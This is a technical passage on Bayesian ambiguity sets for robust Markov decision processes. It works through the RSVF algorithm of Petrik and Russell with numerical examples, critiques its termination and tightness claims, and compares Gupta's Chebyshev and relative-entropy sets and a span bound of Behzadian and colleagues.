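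To write the problem as a linear program, give each candidate $v$ its own vector $q_v$ in $K(v)$ and bound the absolute differences by extra variables $t_{v,i}$, one for each next state $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \psi \\
\text{subject to}\quad & -t_{v,i} \le q_{v,i} - \theta_i \le t_{v,i} && \text{for all } v \in V \text{ and all } i, \\
& \textstyle\sum_i t_{v,i} \le \psi && \text{for all } v \in V, \\
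& q_v^{\mathsf T} v \le g(v) && \text{for all } v \in V, \\
& \theta \text{ and every } q_v \text{ are probability vectors.}
\end{aligned}
$$

With $k$ candidates and $S$ states, the program has $S + 2kS + 1$ variables. RiverSwim with ten candidates has 127, and the planner solves one such program for each of the twelve state-action pairs. Russel suggests speeding this up by coordinate minimization, which improves one variable or group of variables at a time while holding the rest fixed. Petrik and Russell did not evaluate how much computing their method needs, explaining that it is for problems where data are scarcer than computing power.

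The program uses the posterior only through the numbers $g(v)$, one for each candidate value function. Nothing in it keeps the centre near the posterior mean or the observed frequencies, so the ball can end up in a part of the triangle that the data make very unlikely.

### The example with two value functions

Petrik and Russell illustrate the construction with the Dirichlet posterior (4, 3, 6), 90% confidence and two candidates, $v_1 = (0,0,1)$ and $v_2 = (2,1,0)$. They show the result as a picture, but it is easy to work out in numbers, all of them approximate. The 10% quantile is 0.29 for $v_1$ and 0.55 for $v_2$, which gives

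$$K(v_1) = \{\, p : p_3 \le 0.29 \,\}, \qquad K(v_2) = \{\, p : 2p_1 + p_2 \le 0.55 \,\}.$$

In $K(v_2)$ the sum $p_1 + p_2$ is at most 0.55, so $p_3$ is at least 0.45. A vector in $K(v_1)$ and a vector in $K(v_2)$ therefore differ by at least 0.16 in the third entry. Since the entries of each vector sum to 1, the other two entries must also differ by at least 0.16 in total. The L1 distance is therefore at least 0.32, and a ball that touches both sets needs a radius of at least 0.16. The vectors (0, 0.71, 0.29) and (0, 0.55, 0.45) are exactly 0.32 apart, and the point halfway between them, (0, 0.63, 0.37), is an optimal centre.

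For both candidates, the ball's worst-case value equals the required quantile. Under $v_1$ the adversary moves 0.08 of probability away from state 3, giving a worst-case value of 0.29. Under $v_2$ it moves 0.08 from state 2 to state 3, giving 0.55. In the dissertation defence slides, Russel gives the corresponding bound from a 90% credible ball as 0.2 for $v_1$. The nominal value there is 0.48, so the adversary moves 0.28, which implies a radius of about 0.56. The same move under $v_2$ would lower the guarantee to about 0.29.

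The small ball is a very poor description of the transition probabilities, though. Three of the ten observed transitions went to state 1, but the centre gives state 1 no probability. It gives state 2 a probability of 0.63, although only two transitions went there. The posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), is 0.80 away from the centre, five times the radius. State 1 is worthless under $v_1$ but the best state under $v_2$, and state 3 is the reverse. The easiest way to get a low expected value under both is therefore to put most of the probability on state 2, which ranks between them, and the program does this.

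The ball can be badly unsafe for other value functions. Let $v = (0,1,0)$, so that the average is the probability of moving to state 2. The lowest value in the ball is $0.63 - 0.08 = 0.55$, whereas the 10% quantile is near 0.10. The posterior probability that the true value is at least 0.55 is below 1%, so the set gives a planner almost no protection here. The ball therefore contains the true vector with posterior probability below 1%, although it gives a valid 90% guarantee for each of the two value functions in the list.

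The set is also safe for some value functions outside the list. The slides *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) add a third candidate, $(3,1,0)$, which ranks the states in the same order as $v_2$. Its 10% quantile is about 0.71. Its worst case over the ball built for $v_1$ and $v_2$ is lower, at 0.55, so the ball is safe for this candidate without being enlarged.

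The centre in this example is not unique, since any vector $(t,\ 0.63 - t,\ 0.37)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.08 gives the same radius. The choice of centre does not affect the bounds for $v_1$ and $v_2$, but it does affect those for other value functions. At $t = 0.08$ the figure reported for $(0,1,0)$ falls from 0.55 to 0.47, which is still far too high.

### When the radius is zero

A single candidate $v$ causes a more awkward failure, because every vector in $K(v)$ is then an optimal centre with radius zero. The set containing only that vector already intersects $K(v)$. For $v_1$ alone, (0, 0.71, 0.29) and (1, 0, 0) are both optimal. The first gives the exact bound of 0.29, and the second gives a bound of 0. Both bounds are safe, but the second is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative.

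A longer list does not always help. If all the candidates have the same worst state, the vector that puts probability one on that state belongs to every $K(v)$, so a single point again satisfies the program with radius zero. Shared worst states are likely in practice. In the machine problem, for instance, the most worn condition is probably the worst one under any sensible policy, and the planner could then satisfy the program by assuming that every repair leaves the machine in that condition.

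Over an infinite horizon this is extremely pessimistic. If the centre is at the worst state $j$ for every state and action, the robust value of state $s$ is

$$\max_a r_{s,a} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_a r_{j,a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this amounts to one reward in the present state plus nine times the best reward available in the worst state. Petrik and Russell concede that their theorem shows that the estimate is safe, not that it is good. They give the smallest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ as an example of a naive safe estimate, and the degenerate centre can give an estimate close to that.

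An earlier paper by Russel and Petrik (2018), with the same title as the slides, avoids most of this problem. Its linear program requires $q_v^{\mathsf T} v = g(v)$ instead of $q_v^{\mathsf T} v \le g(v)$, so the ball must reach the boundary of $K(v)$, and a vector deep inside is not enough. With one candidate the radius is still zero, but the centre must lie on the boundary and the bound is exact. In the example with $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two programs agree, because the optimal centres lie outside both sets and the nearest vectors are already on the boundaries.

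The inequality and equality versions differ for a list such as $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, where state 1 is always among the worst. With the same posterior, the inequality version accepts both single points in the table below. No single point satisfies the equality version, because the first two value functions require $p_3 = 0.29$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, which add up to 0.39, while the third requires $p_2 + p_3 = 0.52$. The equality version therefore returns a ball around $(0.52, 0.14, 0.33)$ with a radius of about 0.09.

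| Value function | 10% quantile | Point (1, 0, 0) | Point (0.61, 0.10, 0.29) | Ball from the equality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.52 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

All three sets are safe for the whole list. The largest set gives the best bounds, so the radius that the program minimizes does not reliably indicate how tight the guarantee is. Even the equality version falls short of the quantile for the third candidate, because a ball that reaches all three boundaries has to cross one of them.

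Neither the papers nor the dissertation states a rule for choosing among optimal centres, and no released code seems to settle the matter. The documentation of *CRAAM 2.0.0*, the authors' software library, describes only solvers for robust MDPs, which are used after the sets have been built. In one experiment, Petrik and Russell ran the construction on a single transition to five states with known values from 1 to 5. The estimate exceeded the true value in about 5% of trials, which is what 95% confidence allows. A centre deep inside $K(v)$ would have produced fewer violations, so the implementation probably chose a point on or near the boundary, either by an explicit rule or because it still used the equality constraint.

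Anyone who implements the published version needs to supply a rule for choosing among the optimal centres. A simple one is to solve a second linear program that keeps the radius at its minimum and picks the optimal centre closest to the posterior mean. The guarantee still applies because it holds for every optimal centre. With one candidate, this rule normally puts the centre on the boundary of $K(v)$. For the list in the table, it selects (0.61, 0.10, 0.29) rather than (1, 0, 0).

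## Growing the list until the computed value function is covered

The ball $L(V)$ is safe for every value function in the list $V$, but it needs to be safe for the robust value function, which depends on the ball. In RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), the algorithm of Petrik and Russell, the planner guesses a list, builds the sets, solves the robust MDP and checks whether the sets are safe for the resulting value function. If they are not, the planner adds that value function to the list and repeats the process.

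### The algorithm step by step

1. Pick an initial value function $v_0$, start with an empty list and set $k = 0$.
2. Add $v_k$ to the list. The result is $V_{k+1}$.
3. For every state and action, build the ambiguity set $\mathcal P^{k+1}_{s,a} = L_{s,a}(V_{k+1})$.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets to get a value function $v_{k+1}$ and a policy $\pi_{k+1}$.
5. For every state and action, test whether $\mathcal P^{k+1}_{s,a}$ has a vector in common with $K_{s,a}(v_{k+1})$. If every set passes, return $\pi_{k+1}$ and the average of $v_{k+1}$ over the starting states. Otherwise increase $k$ by one and go back to step 2.

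The test in step 5 compares the adversary's minimum of $p^{\mathsf T} v_{k+1}$ over the set, which the planner already has from step 4, with the quantile $g_{s,a}(v_{k+1})$. A set passes if the minimum is no higher than the quantile.

In the example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, the first pass is the same as the failed attempt that started from the mean estimates. The sets contain only $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.4$, and the robust values are 4 for $b$ and 4.7 for $a$. State $b$ passes the test, but $a$ fails because its quantile is only 4.3.

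The algorithm therefore adds the new value function to the list. This function gives $c$ a higher value than $b$, and a bad enough vector for it must have $p \ge 0.7$. The smallest ball that meets both requirements at $a$ is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. In the second pass, the value of $a$ is 4.3, which equals the quantile, and the algorithm stops.

The final value function in this run is not on the list, since $a$ has value 4.7 in the last entry and 4.3 in the result. Petrik and Russell write that the list grows until it contains the robust value function, but their stopping test is weaker and requires only that the sets be safe for that function.

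The 2018 version of the algorithm, by Russel and Petrik, always starts from the mean model's value function, $v_0$, and tests the ambiguity sets before solving the robust MDP. The planner builds the first sets to be safe for $v_0$ and then tests them at $v_0$, so they always pass. If followed exactly, the procedure stops at once and returns the mean model's policy and value, which carry no guarantee. The 2019 version avoids this by solving the robust MDP before the first test.

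### Why the final number is safe

Suppose the algorithm stops with the value function $\hat v$, the policy $\hat\pi$ and the sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Every set has passed, so

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} p^{\mathsf T} \hat v \ \le\ g_{s,a}(\hat v) \qquad \text{for all } s, a.$$

By the definition of value at risk, the true average $(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T} \hat v$ is at least $g_{s,a}(\hat v)$ with probability at least $1 - \delta/(SA)$. By the union bound, this holds for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$. When it does, the robust update of $\hat v$ is no higher than the true update, so the comparison lemma implies that $\hat v \le v$ in every state, where $v$ is the true value function of $\hat\pi$. Averaging over the starting states shows that the reported return is a safe estimate.

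If the quantiles are exact, repeating the test until it passes does not increase the chance of error here, although such repetition usually does. Given the data, the whole run is a fixed computation, and the theorem concerns only the final vector $\hat v$, regardless of the number of rounds.

The proof also has slack that Petrik and Russell do not use. The comparison lemma needs the inequality only for the actions that $\hat\pi$ takes, so $S$ inequalities are enough instead of $SA$. Since the data determine $\hat\pi$ as well as $\hat v$, the planner could accept a risk of $\delta/S$ at each pair and ignore failures at actions the policy never takes. For RiverSwim at 95% confidence with 1,000 samples, $g(v)$ would then be the ninth smallest average instead of the fifth.

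The theorem does not guarantee tightness, so it does not rule out the degenerate centres that the published linear program allows. In the three-state example, the solver may return $q = 0$ instead of $q = 0.4$, which gives state $b$ a value of 0. The first pass fails at $a$ as before, and the second gives $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$. Every set then passes, so the theorem certifies 1.5 just as it certifies the 4.3 obtained with $q = 0.4$.

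Petrik and Russell's own example contradicts their poster, which describes the RSVF set as a "tight outer approximation" of the intersection of all the optimal half-spaces. With the Dirichlet posterior (4, 3, 6), the posterior mean lies in every half-space, and so in their intersection, but it lies far outside the ball for $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that it has no principled analysis of how tight the method is compared with the alternatives.

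### When the test keeps failing

Petrik and Russell say that RSVF may never terminate. A value function that fails the test joins the list, and all later sets are safe for it, so it cannot come back in a later round. But there are infinitely many value functions, so this does not rule out an endless run that produces a new one each round.

The algorithm is guaranteed to stop if every state-action pair has only two possible next states. Safety then depends only on which of the two is worth more, so a pair can fail only when the computed value function ranks its next states in a way that no earlier candidate did. This can happen at most twice per pair, and twice only if the initial guess gave both states the same value. Every round before the last has at least one failure, so there are at most $2SA + 1$ rounds. With three or more next states, there are infinitely many directions to guard against,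 and this bound no longer applies.

Russel observes in his dissertation that each round takes polynomial time, and concludes that the algorithm "belongs to P-complete class". That does not follow. The time for one round puts no limit on the number of rounds, and the same paragraph concedes that the algorithm might not terminate. (P-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time, which is a different matter.)

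In practice, Petrik and Russell's implementation caps the number of rounds at 100 and then switches to credible regions. If the planner switches every pair, the result is still safe, but it is just the credible-region bound, so RSVF has no advantage. The published results don't include how many rounds the runs took or how often the switch happened. One hundred rounds on RiverSwim would require 1,200 linear programs, the last twelve with 1,207 variables each.

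The preprint of Petrik and Russell proposes a less drastic fallback, repeated by Russel, that uses credible regions only for the state-action pairs that fail. This preserves more of the gain but needs another step to be safe, because changing some of the sets changes the robust value function, and the pairs that passed were checked against the old one.

Suppose in the last permitted round, state $b$ has value 6 and fails, while $a$ passes with the single value $p = 0.3$. If a credible region then lowers the value of $b$ to 4, the ranking flips as before, and $a$ is again overvalued at 4.7.

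The remedy is to solve the robust MDP again after the switch, test the remaining pairs at the new value function, and switch any that fail. A pair with a credible region passes at every value function, so it doesn't need to be tested again. Each repetition switches at least one more pair, so there are at most $SA$ repetitions, or twelve for RiverSwim. In the worst case, every pair ends up with a credible region.

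A careful planner would solve the credible-region model in any case and report the higher of the two safe estimates, together with its policy. Both estimates are fixed given the data, so choosing between them does not weaken the guarantee. The reported estimate is then never lower than the one from credible regions alone.

### Do the value functions fall in every round?

Russel and Petrik state in the 2018 paper that "it can be readily shown" that the value functions never increase between rounds. They suggest stopping once the values fall below those from credible regions. Even if the values fell every round, the procedure might never stop, because the decreases could shrink towards zero while the values were still above that level.

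The claim does not follow from the fact that the radius never shrinks as the list grows, because the centre can move and the new ball need not contain the old one. For example, the ball for $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$ has a radius of 0.16, and its lowest average for the value function $(3,1,0)$ is 0.55. Adding $(0,1,0)$ to the list moves the centre from $(0, 0.63, 0.37)$ to about $(0.30, 0.25, 0.44)$ and raises the radius to 0.31. The lowest average for $(3,1,0)$ rises to 0.70, so the adversary can do less harm even though the radius has almost doubled.

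A better argument compares the old and new sets only at the current value function $v_k$. If a pair failed, its old minimum was above the quantile $g(v_k)$. The new set is safe for $v_k$, so its minimum is at or below the quantile, and the value falls. But if a pair passed, its old minimum may have been well below the quantile, and rebuilding the set can raise it.

This can happen in the 2018 version, whose linear program requires each ball to reach the boundary of $K(v)$. With the same posterior at 90% confidence, suppose the three next states are worth $(0,1,1)$ in the mean model but $(0,0,1)$ in the robust one. For the first list, any single point with $p_2 + p_3 = 0.52$ satisfies the program, such as $(0.48, 0.42, 0.10)$. At the robust values, this point gives an average of 0.10, which is below the quantile of 0.29, so the pair passes. If another pair fails, the list grows, and the program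 also requires the ball to reach $p_3 = 0.29$. The only solution with radius zero is then $(0.48, 0.23, 0.29)$, which raises the average from 0.10 to 0.29.

In the 2019 version, the old ball is still a smallest ball after a pass, because it already meets the new requirement. The value can rise only if the solver happens to return another smallest ball with a different centre.

The planner can make the 2018 claim true by rebuilding a set only where the test failed and leaving all the others alone. Let $\widehat T_k$ be the robust update with the sets of round $k$. At $v_k$, every pair's new minimum is then at most its old one, so

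$$\widehat T_{k+1} v_k \ \le\ \widehat T_k v_k = v_k.$$

Applying $\widehat T_{k+1}$ again preserves the inequality, because lowering the values of the next states cannot raise the result. Repeated updates therefore produce a falling sequence that converges to $v_{k+1}$, so $v_{k+1} \le v_k$ in every state. However, a value that has dropped too low can never rise again, so in the example the planner would keep 0.10 and never reach 0.29.

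### Stopping with a small correction

The planner can also stop before every set passes and subtract a margin for the sets that still fail. Neither version of the paper contains the following derivation.

Let $\eta$ be the largest amount by which any pair fails, that is, the largest excess of the adversary's minimum over the quantile $g_{s,a}(\hat v)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true average is at least its quantile, and then

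$$\hat v = \widehat T^{\hat\pi} \hat v \ \le\ T^{\hat\pi} \hat v + \gamma\eta.$$

Now lower $\hat v$ by the same constant in every state:

$$u = \hat v - c, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma \eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Lowering all values by $c$ lowers the true update by $\gamma c$, so

$$T^{\hat\pi} u = T^{\hat\pi}\hat v - \gamma c \ \ge\ \hat v - \gamma\eta - \gamma c = \hat v - c = u.$$

The second-to-last step uses $\gamma\eta = (1-\gamma)c$. If one true update does not lower $u$, further updates do not lower it either, and they converge to the true value function of $\hat\pi$. So $u$ is a lower bound on that function, and the planner can report $u$ averaged over the starting states.

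The same idea applies to the three-state example, which has no discounting. The first pass fails by 0.4 at $a$, and only one move from $a$ is uncertain in this way, so the planner can subtract 0.4 once and report $4.7 - 0.4 = 4.3$ without a second pass. Over an infinite horizon the error can recur at every step, so the margin is larger, at nine times $\eta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

To make the margin small, the planner needs a round in which $\eta$ is small. This happens whenever a computed value function comes close to an earlier one. Suppose $v_k$ differs from an earlier candidate $v_j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. The set of round $k$ is safe for $v_j$, so it contains a vector $q$ with $q^{\mathsf T} v_j \le g(v_j)$. Replacing $v_j$ by $v_k$ changes every average by at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore changes the quantile by at most $\varepsilon$ as well. (The value-at-risk update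 of Lobo and colleagues is a contraction for the same reason.) This gives

$$q^{\mathsf T} v_k \ \le\ q^{\mathsf T} v_j + \varepsilon \ \le\ g(v_j) + \varepsilon \ \le\ g(v_k) + 2\varepsilon.$$

So no pair fails by more than $2\varepsilon$, and subtracting $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ restores safety.

Such a near-repeat must eventually occur. If all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, every value function lies in a box with side length

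$$D = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The box can be divided into $\lceil D/\varepsilon \rceil^S$ cubes with sides of at most $\varepsilon$. If the initial guess also lies in the box, two value functions must share a cube after at most that many rounds. An endless run of RSVF would therefore contain rounds with arbitrarily small failures.

The bound is finite but very large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted margin of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 1/180 and $D$ is 10. For six states, the bound is then $1800^6$, or about $3 \times 10^{19}$ rounds.

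The counting argument follows *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009), which studies a similar loop. The method optimizes a design against a short list of scenarios, finds the scenario that violates the constraints most, adds it to the list and repeats. The bound on the number of iterations is also exponential in the number of variables, but Mutapcic and Boyd report that actual runs are far shorter. In one example, they chose the weights of forty antennas with uncertain positions, and the method converged in 20 iterations. This is encouraging for RSVF but isn't evidence about it, because a new scenario in their method only adds a constraint to a fixed problem, whereas a new candidate in RSVF can move the whole ambiguity set.

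Rebuilding only the failed sets gives a much better bound on the number of rounds. The value functions then fall in every round after the first, and the sum of their entries can fall by at most $SD$ in total. Each round that changes some entry by more than $\varepsilon$ lowers the sum by more than $\varepsilon$, so after about $SD/\varepsilon$ rounds two consecutive value functions must lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The failure is also at most $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, because the averages can no longer rise between the two rounds. In the same six-state example, $\varepsilon$ can now be 1/90, which gives about 5,400 rounds. For a fixed margin, this number grows in proportion to the number of states.

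### Old candidates and the first guess

RSVF never removes a candidate, although most are obsolete by the end. The early ones are value functions of models that the planner has since rejected, and the final answer does not need to be safe for them. Keeping them takes computing time and can loosen the bound.

Suppose the initial guess of the value function at three next states is $(0,0,1)$, the first pass gives $(2,1,0)$ and the second gives $(3,1,0)$. With the Dirichlet posterior (4, 3, 6), the run stops there with a guaranteed average of 0.55, although the posterior supports about 0.71. If the planner drops the initial guess and builds a set for $(2,1,0)$ alone, choosing the centre closest to the posterior mean, the guaranteed average at $(3,1,0)$ is about 0.71. Keeping the wrong initial guess in the list therefore lowers the bound by more than a fifth.

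The safety theorem still holds if the planner drops old candidates, because it depends only on the final test. But a failed value function might then return, so the run might cycle. Mutapcic and Boyd tried something similar on a problem with 50 variables, keeping at most 250 scenarios. Convergence became slower and more erratic, but the method still reached the optimum. A planner who rebuilds only the failed sets can drop old candidates without this risk, because the proof that the values fall and the bound of $SD/\varepsilon$ both require each new set to be safe only for the latest value function.

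The first guess stays on the list, so it affects every later set. The 2019 paper leaves the choice of first guess open. In the three-state example, starting from the mean model led to the failed first pass. A natural alternative is the value function from credible regions. It is too low in general, but it includes the penalty for scarce data and so may rank the states more accurately. In the example it ranks $b$ below $c$, so the planner guards against $p = 0.7$ from the outset, and the first pass returns 4.3 and stops. Starting with this value function also makes the fallback answer available in advance.

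A guess of zero everywhere is also harmless. Every transition vector then gives the same average value, so $K(v_0)$ contains all of them and the guess never constrains a later set. If the planner breaks ties by choosing the centre closest to the posterior mean, the first pass solves the mean model.

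## Sets that stay safe for every value function

RSVF has to test its answer because its sets are safe only for the value functions on a list. Two other methods need no test because their sets are safe for every value function. Gupta looks for the smallest set that is safe for each value function separately. Behzadian and colleagues keep a full credible region and use a guess at the value function only to choose its shape.

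### Turning a lower bound into a set

A closed convex set $\mathcal P$ is safe for each value function separately if and only if

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} v \ \le\ g(v) \qquad \text{for all } v,$$

where $g(v)$ is again the value at risk of the average next-state value. The left side, as a function of $v$, is the support function of the set. (Gupta works with costs, so there it is a maximum and the inequality points the other way.) A support function determines its set completely. If $\varphi$ is continuous and concave, and doubles whenever $v$ doubles, and likewise for every other positive factor, it is the support function of exactly one closed convex set:

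$$\mathcal P_\varphi = \{\, p : p^{\mathsf T} v \ge \varphi(v) \ \text{ for all } v \,\}.$$

The planner can therefore look for a function instead of a set. Any such $\varphi$ that never exceeds $g$ gives a safe set, and a $\varphi$ closer to $g$ gives a smaller one. Intersecting all the half-spaces $H(v)$ is the same as using $g$ as $\varphi$. This fails when $g$ is not concave.

Gupta's general-purpose choice comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Any random variable falls more than $k$ standard deviations below its mean with probability at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

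$$g(v) \ \ge\ \bar p^{\mathsf T} v - k \sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, v}, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

where $\bar p$ and $\Sigma$ are the posterior mean and covariance matrix. The right side is concave, and the matching set is an ellipsoid around the mean:

$$\{\, p : (p - \bar p)^{\mathsf T} \Sigma^{-1} (p - \bar p) \le k^2 \,\}.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $\Sigma$ is singular, and the formula uses the inverse on all but one of the entries. The planner may discard the parts of the ellipsoid with negative probabilities without losing the guarantee. This construction needs only the mean and covariance, so it works for any posterior the planner can sample.

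For a Dirichlet posterior whose parameters sum to $\tau_0$, Gupta has a second set that uses more of the distribution's structure:

$$\Big\{\, p : \sum_i \bar p_i \log \frac{\bar p_i}{p_i} \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\tau_0} \,\Big\}.$$

The sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $p$ is from the mean. The radius follows from a short calculation. A Dirichlet vector has the same distribution as independent gamma variables $G_i$ divided by their sum, so its average value is at most $t$ exactly when $\sum_i (v_i - t) G_i \le 0$. By the exponential form of Markov's inequality, for any $s \ge 0$ that keeps the logarithms below defined,

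$$\Pr\big(\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v \le t\big) \ \le\ \exp\Big( -\tau_0 \sum_i \bar p_i \log\big(1 + s (v_i - t)\big) \Big).$$

For $t$ below the posterior mean, the sum at the best $s$ equals the smallest relative entropy of any vector whose average is at most $t$. If $t$ lies below every average in the set, this entropy exceeds $\log(1/\alpha)/\tau_0$, so the probability is below $\alpha$. The lowest average in the set therefore cannot exceed the value at risk.

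The ten observed transitions give a Dirichlet posterior of (4, 3, 6). The 90% credible ball is centered on the exact posterior mean and has the radius implied by Russel's slides, about 0.56.

| Value function | 10% quantile | Chebyshev ellipsoid | Relative-entropy set | Credible ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

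Every entry is safe, whereas the RSVF ball built for the first two value functions gave an unsafe 0.55 for the third. The planner gives up tightness at the value function that matters to get protection for every value function. With so little data, the loss of tightness is large, and the Chebyshev ellipsoid does worse than the credible ball it is meant to improve on.

### Why separate safety is enough

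To use either set in a robust MDP, the planner sets $\alpha = \delta/(SA)$, builds one set for each state and action, and solves the model once. The resulting $\hat v$ is fixed given the data, so the same argument as for RSVF shows that the return is a safe estimate, and no final test is needed.

Gupta proved a general version of this argument and identified when it can fail. The guarantee holds if the solution is independent of the unknown parameters given the data, as it is when the data determine the solution. It can fail if the robust problem has several optimal solutions and the planner uses a second, held-out dataset to choose between them. The held-out data contain information about the true parameters that the posterior lacks, so the planner may choose the solution for which the set gives no protection. The planner can avoid this by including the second dataset in the posterior before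 building the sets.

A frequentist guarantee does not allow the same reduction in the size of the set. Gupta showed that any closed convex set with a frequentist guarantee for all linear functions must be a confidence region, the frequentist counterpart of a credible region.

### How much larger than necessary

With finite data there may be no smallest safe set to compare against. As data accumulate, however, the posterior approaches a normal distribution. The value at risk then equals the Chebyshev bound with $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ in place of $k$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The matching set is therefore the same ellipsoid with radius $z$:

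$$\mathcal E = \{\, p : (p - \bar p)^{\mathsf T} \Sigma^{-1} (p - \bar p) \le z^2 \,\}.$$

For a given $v$, the adversary's best choice is

$$p = \bar p - z\, \frac{\Sigma v}{\sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, v}},$$

and its average is exactly $g(v)$. One set thus gives the exact bound for every value function at once. The planner can build it before knowing $\hat v$ and loses nothing by doing so, which means that the circular dependency disappears in the limit.

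The ellipsoid is small. At $\alpha = 0.05$, where $z = 1.645$, it contains the true vector with a probability of only 39% when there are five possible next states, and almost never when there are fifty.

A credible region has to be larger. With $S$ next states, the squared distance $(\tilde p - \bar p)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde p - \bar p)$ has a chi-square distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom under the normal posterior. An ellipsoid with a radius below $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}$ therefore contains less than $1-\alpha$ of the posterior, and so does any set inside it. A credible region must stick out somewhere, so in at least one direction it exceeds $\mathcal E$ by a factor of at least

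$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

which grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. Gupta's own sets exceed $\mathcal E$ by a factor that does not depend on the number of states at all:

| Risk α | Chebyshev ellipsoid | Relative-entropy set | Credible region, 5 next states | Credible region, 50 next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 2.18 | 6.15 |
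| 0.05 | 2.65 | 1.49 | 1.87 | 4.95 |
| 0.01 | 4.28 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 10.23 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 2.99 |

(Gupta prints 2.02 instead of 1.87 for five outcomes at $\alpha = 0.05$, because that table uses $S$ degrees of freedom where the theorem has $S - 1$.)

The union bound requires a small $\alpha$, which favours the relative-entropy set. For RiverSwim at 95% overall confidence, $\alpha = 0.05/12$, which makes the Chebyshev ellipsoid nearly six times too large and the relative-entropy set only 1.25 times too large. The relative-entropy set improves on the best credible region only when there are at least four next states. With three, the two factors are equal, because the chi-square quantile with two degrees of freedom is exactly $2\log(1/\alpha)$. The relative-entropy set therefore offers little gain over the credible region in problems like RiverSwim, where each action leads to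 a few neighbouring positions.

A credible region is larger than Gupta's sets, but it protects against every function of the unknown probabilities, whereas Gupta's sets protect only against concave ones (in the cost formulation). Protecting against even one particular convex quadratic function requires a set about as large as a credible region. A robust MDP does not need this extra protection, because the average next-state value is linear in $p$. Credible regions are still a common choice. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025), which treats a class of equilibrium problems, notes that covering the truth implies a feasibility guarantee from earlier work, and then looks for the smallest region that covers it.

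Gupta tested the sets on investment portfolios instead of MDPs. The true distribution was uniform over 72 months of returns on twelve industry indices, and the portfolios were built using only random samples from it. Each portfolio had to keep its average loss in the worst 10% of months below 3%. With 72 outcomes, a credible region is about seven times the smallest size. Over 1,000 repetitions, portfolios built with the smaller sets stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. Portfolios built with the confidence regions also stayed within it but earned much less, and with around 250 observations these regions sometimes allowed no investment at all. The test was frequentist, since it fixed the true distribution and redrew the data, so the Bayesian sets' guarantee did not ensure that they would pass.

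These results don't justify using the radius $z$ with little data, and the limit theorem also assumes that every next state in the model has a positive true probability. In the ten-observation example at 90% confidence, the ellipsoid $\mathcal E$ gives 0.625 for the value function $(1,0,1)$, against an exact quantile of 0.615. The true average is at least 0.625 with a probability of 88.7%, slightly below the intended 90%. At RiverSwim's risk of 0.42% per pair, the ellipsoid gives 0.47 against a quantile of 0.42, and the actual risk is about 1.2%, nearly three times what the planner accepted. The error is larger here because normal approximations are worst in the tails, and the union bound requires quantiles far into the tails.

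### Shaping a credible region around a guess

A credible region must be too large in some direction, but the planner can choose which one. The half-space $H(v)$ is an extreme case, since it is exact for $v$ and very large in other directions. Under a normal posterior, even a region that is symmetric around the mean needs to extend only $\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2)$ standard deviations in the direction of $v$ if it is unrestricted in all other directions. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is 1.19 times the exact radius, regardless of the number of states.

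Behzadian and colleagues measure the relevant width by the span of the set. Let $z_i = r_i + \gamma \hat v_i$ be the value of moving to state $i$, where the reward may now depend on the next state. The span is the largest difference between the averages of two members:

$$\beta_z(\mathcal P_{s,a}) = \max_{p_1, p_2 \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} (p_1 - p_2)^{\mathsf T} z.$$

Let $y^\star$ be the best value of the percentile criterion and $\hat\rho$ the robust return. If the ambiguity set is a credible region and $\delta < 1/2$, then

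$$0 \ \le\ y^\star - \hat\rho \ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s,a}\ \beta_{\hat z_{s,a}}(\mathcal P_{s,a}).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\rho$ is a safe estimate and $y^\star$ is the highest safe estimate. For the second, let $\beta$ be the largest span and suppose that the true probabilities lie in the set. For any action, the true average is at most $\beta$ above the adversary's minimum, so one true update raises $\hat v$ by at most $\beta$. Over an infinite horizon the excess adds up to at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy has a true return above $\hat\rho + \beta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $y^\star$ were above the bound, the best policy's true return would also exceed it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot both be above one half.

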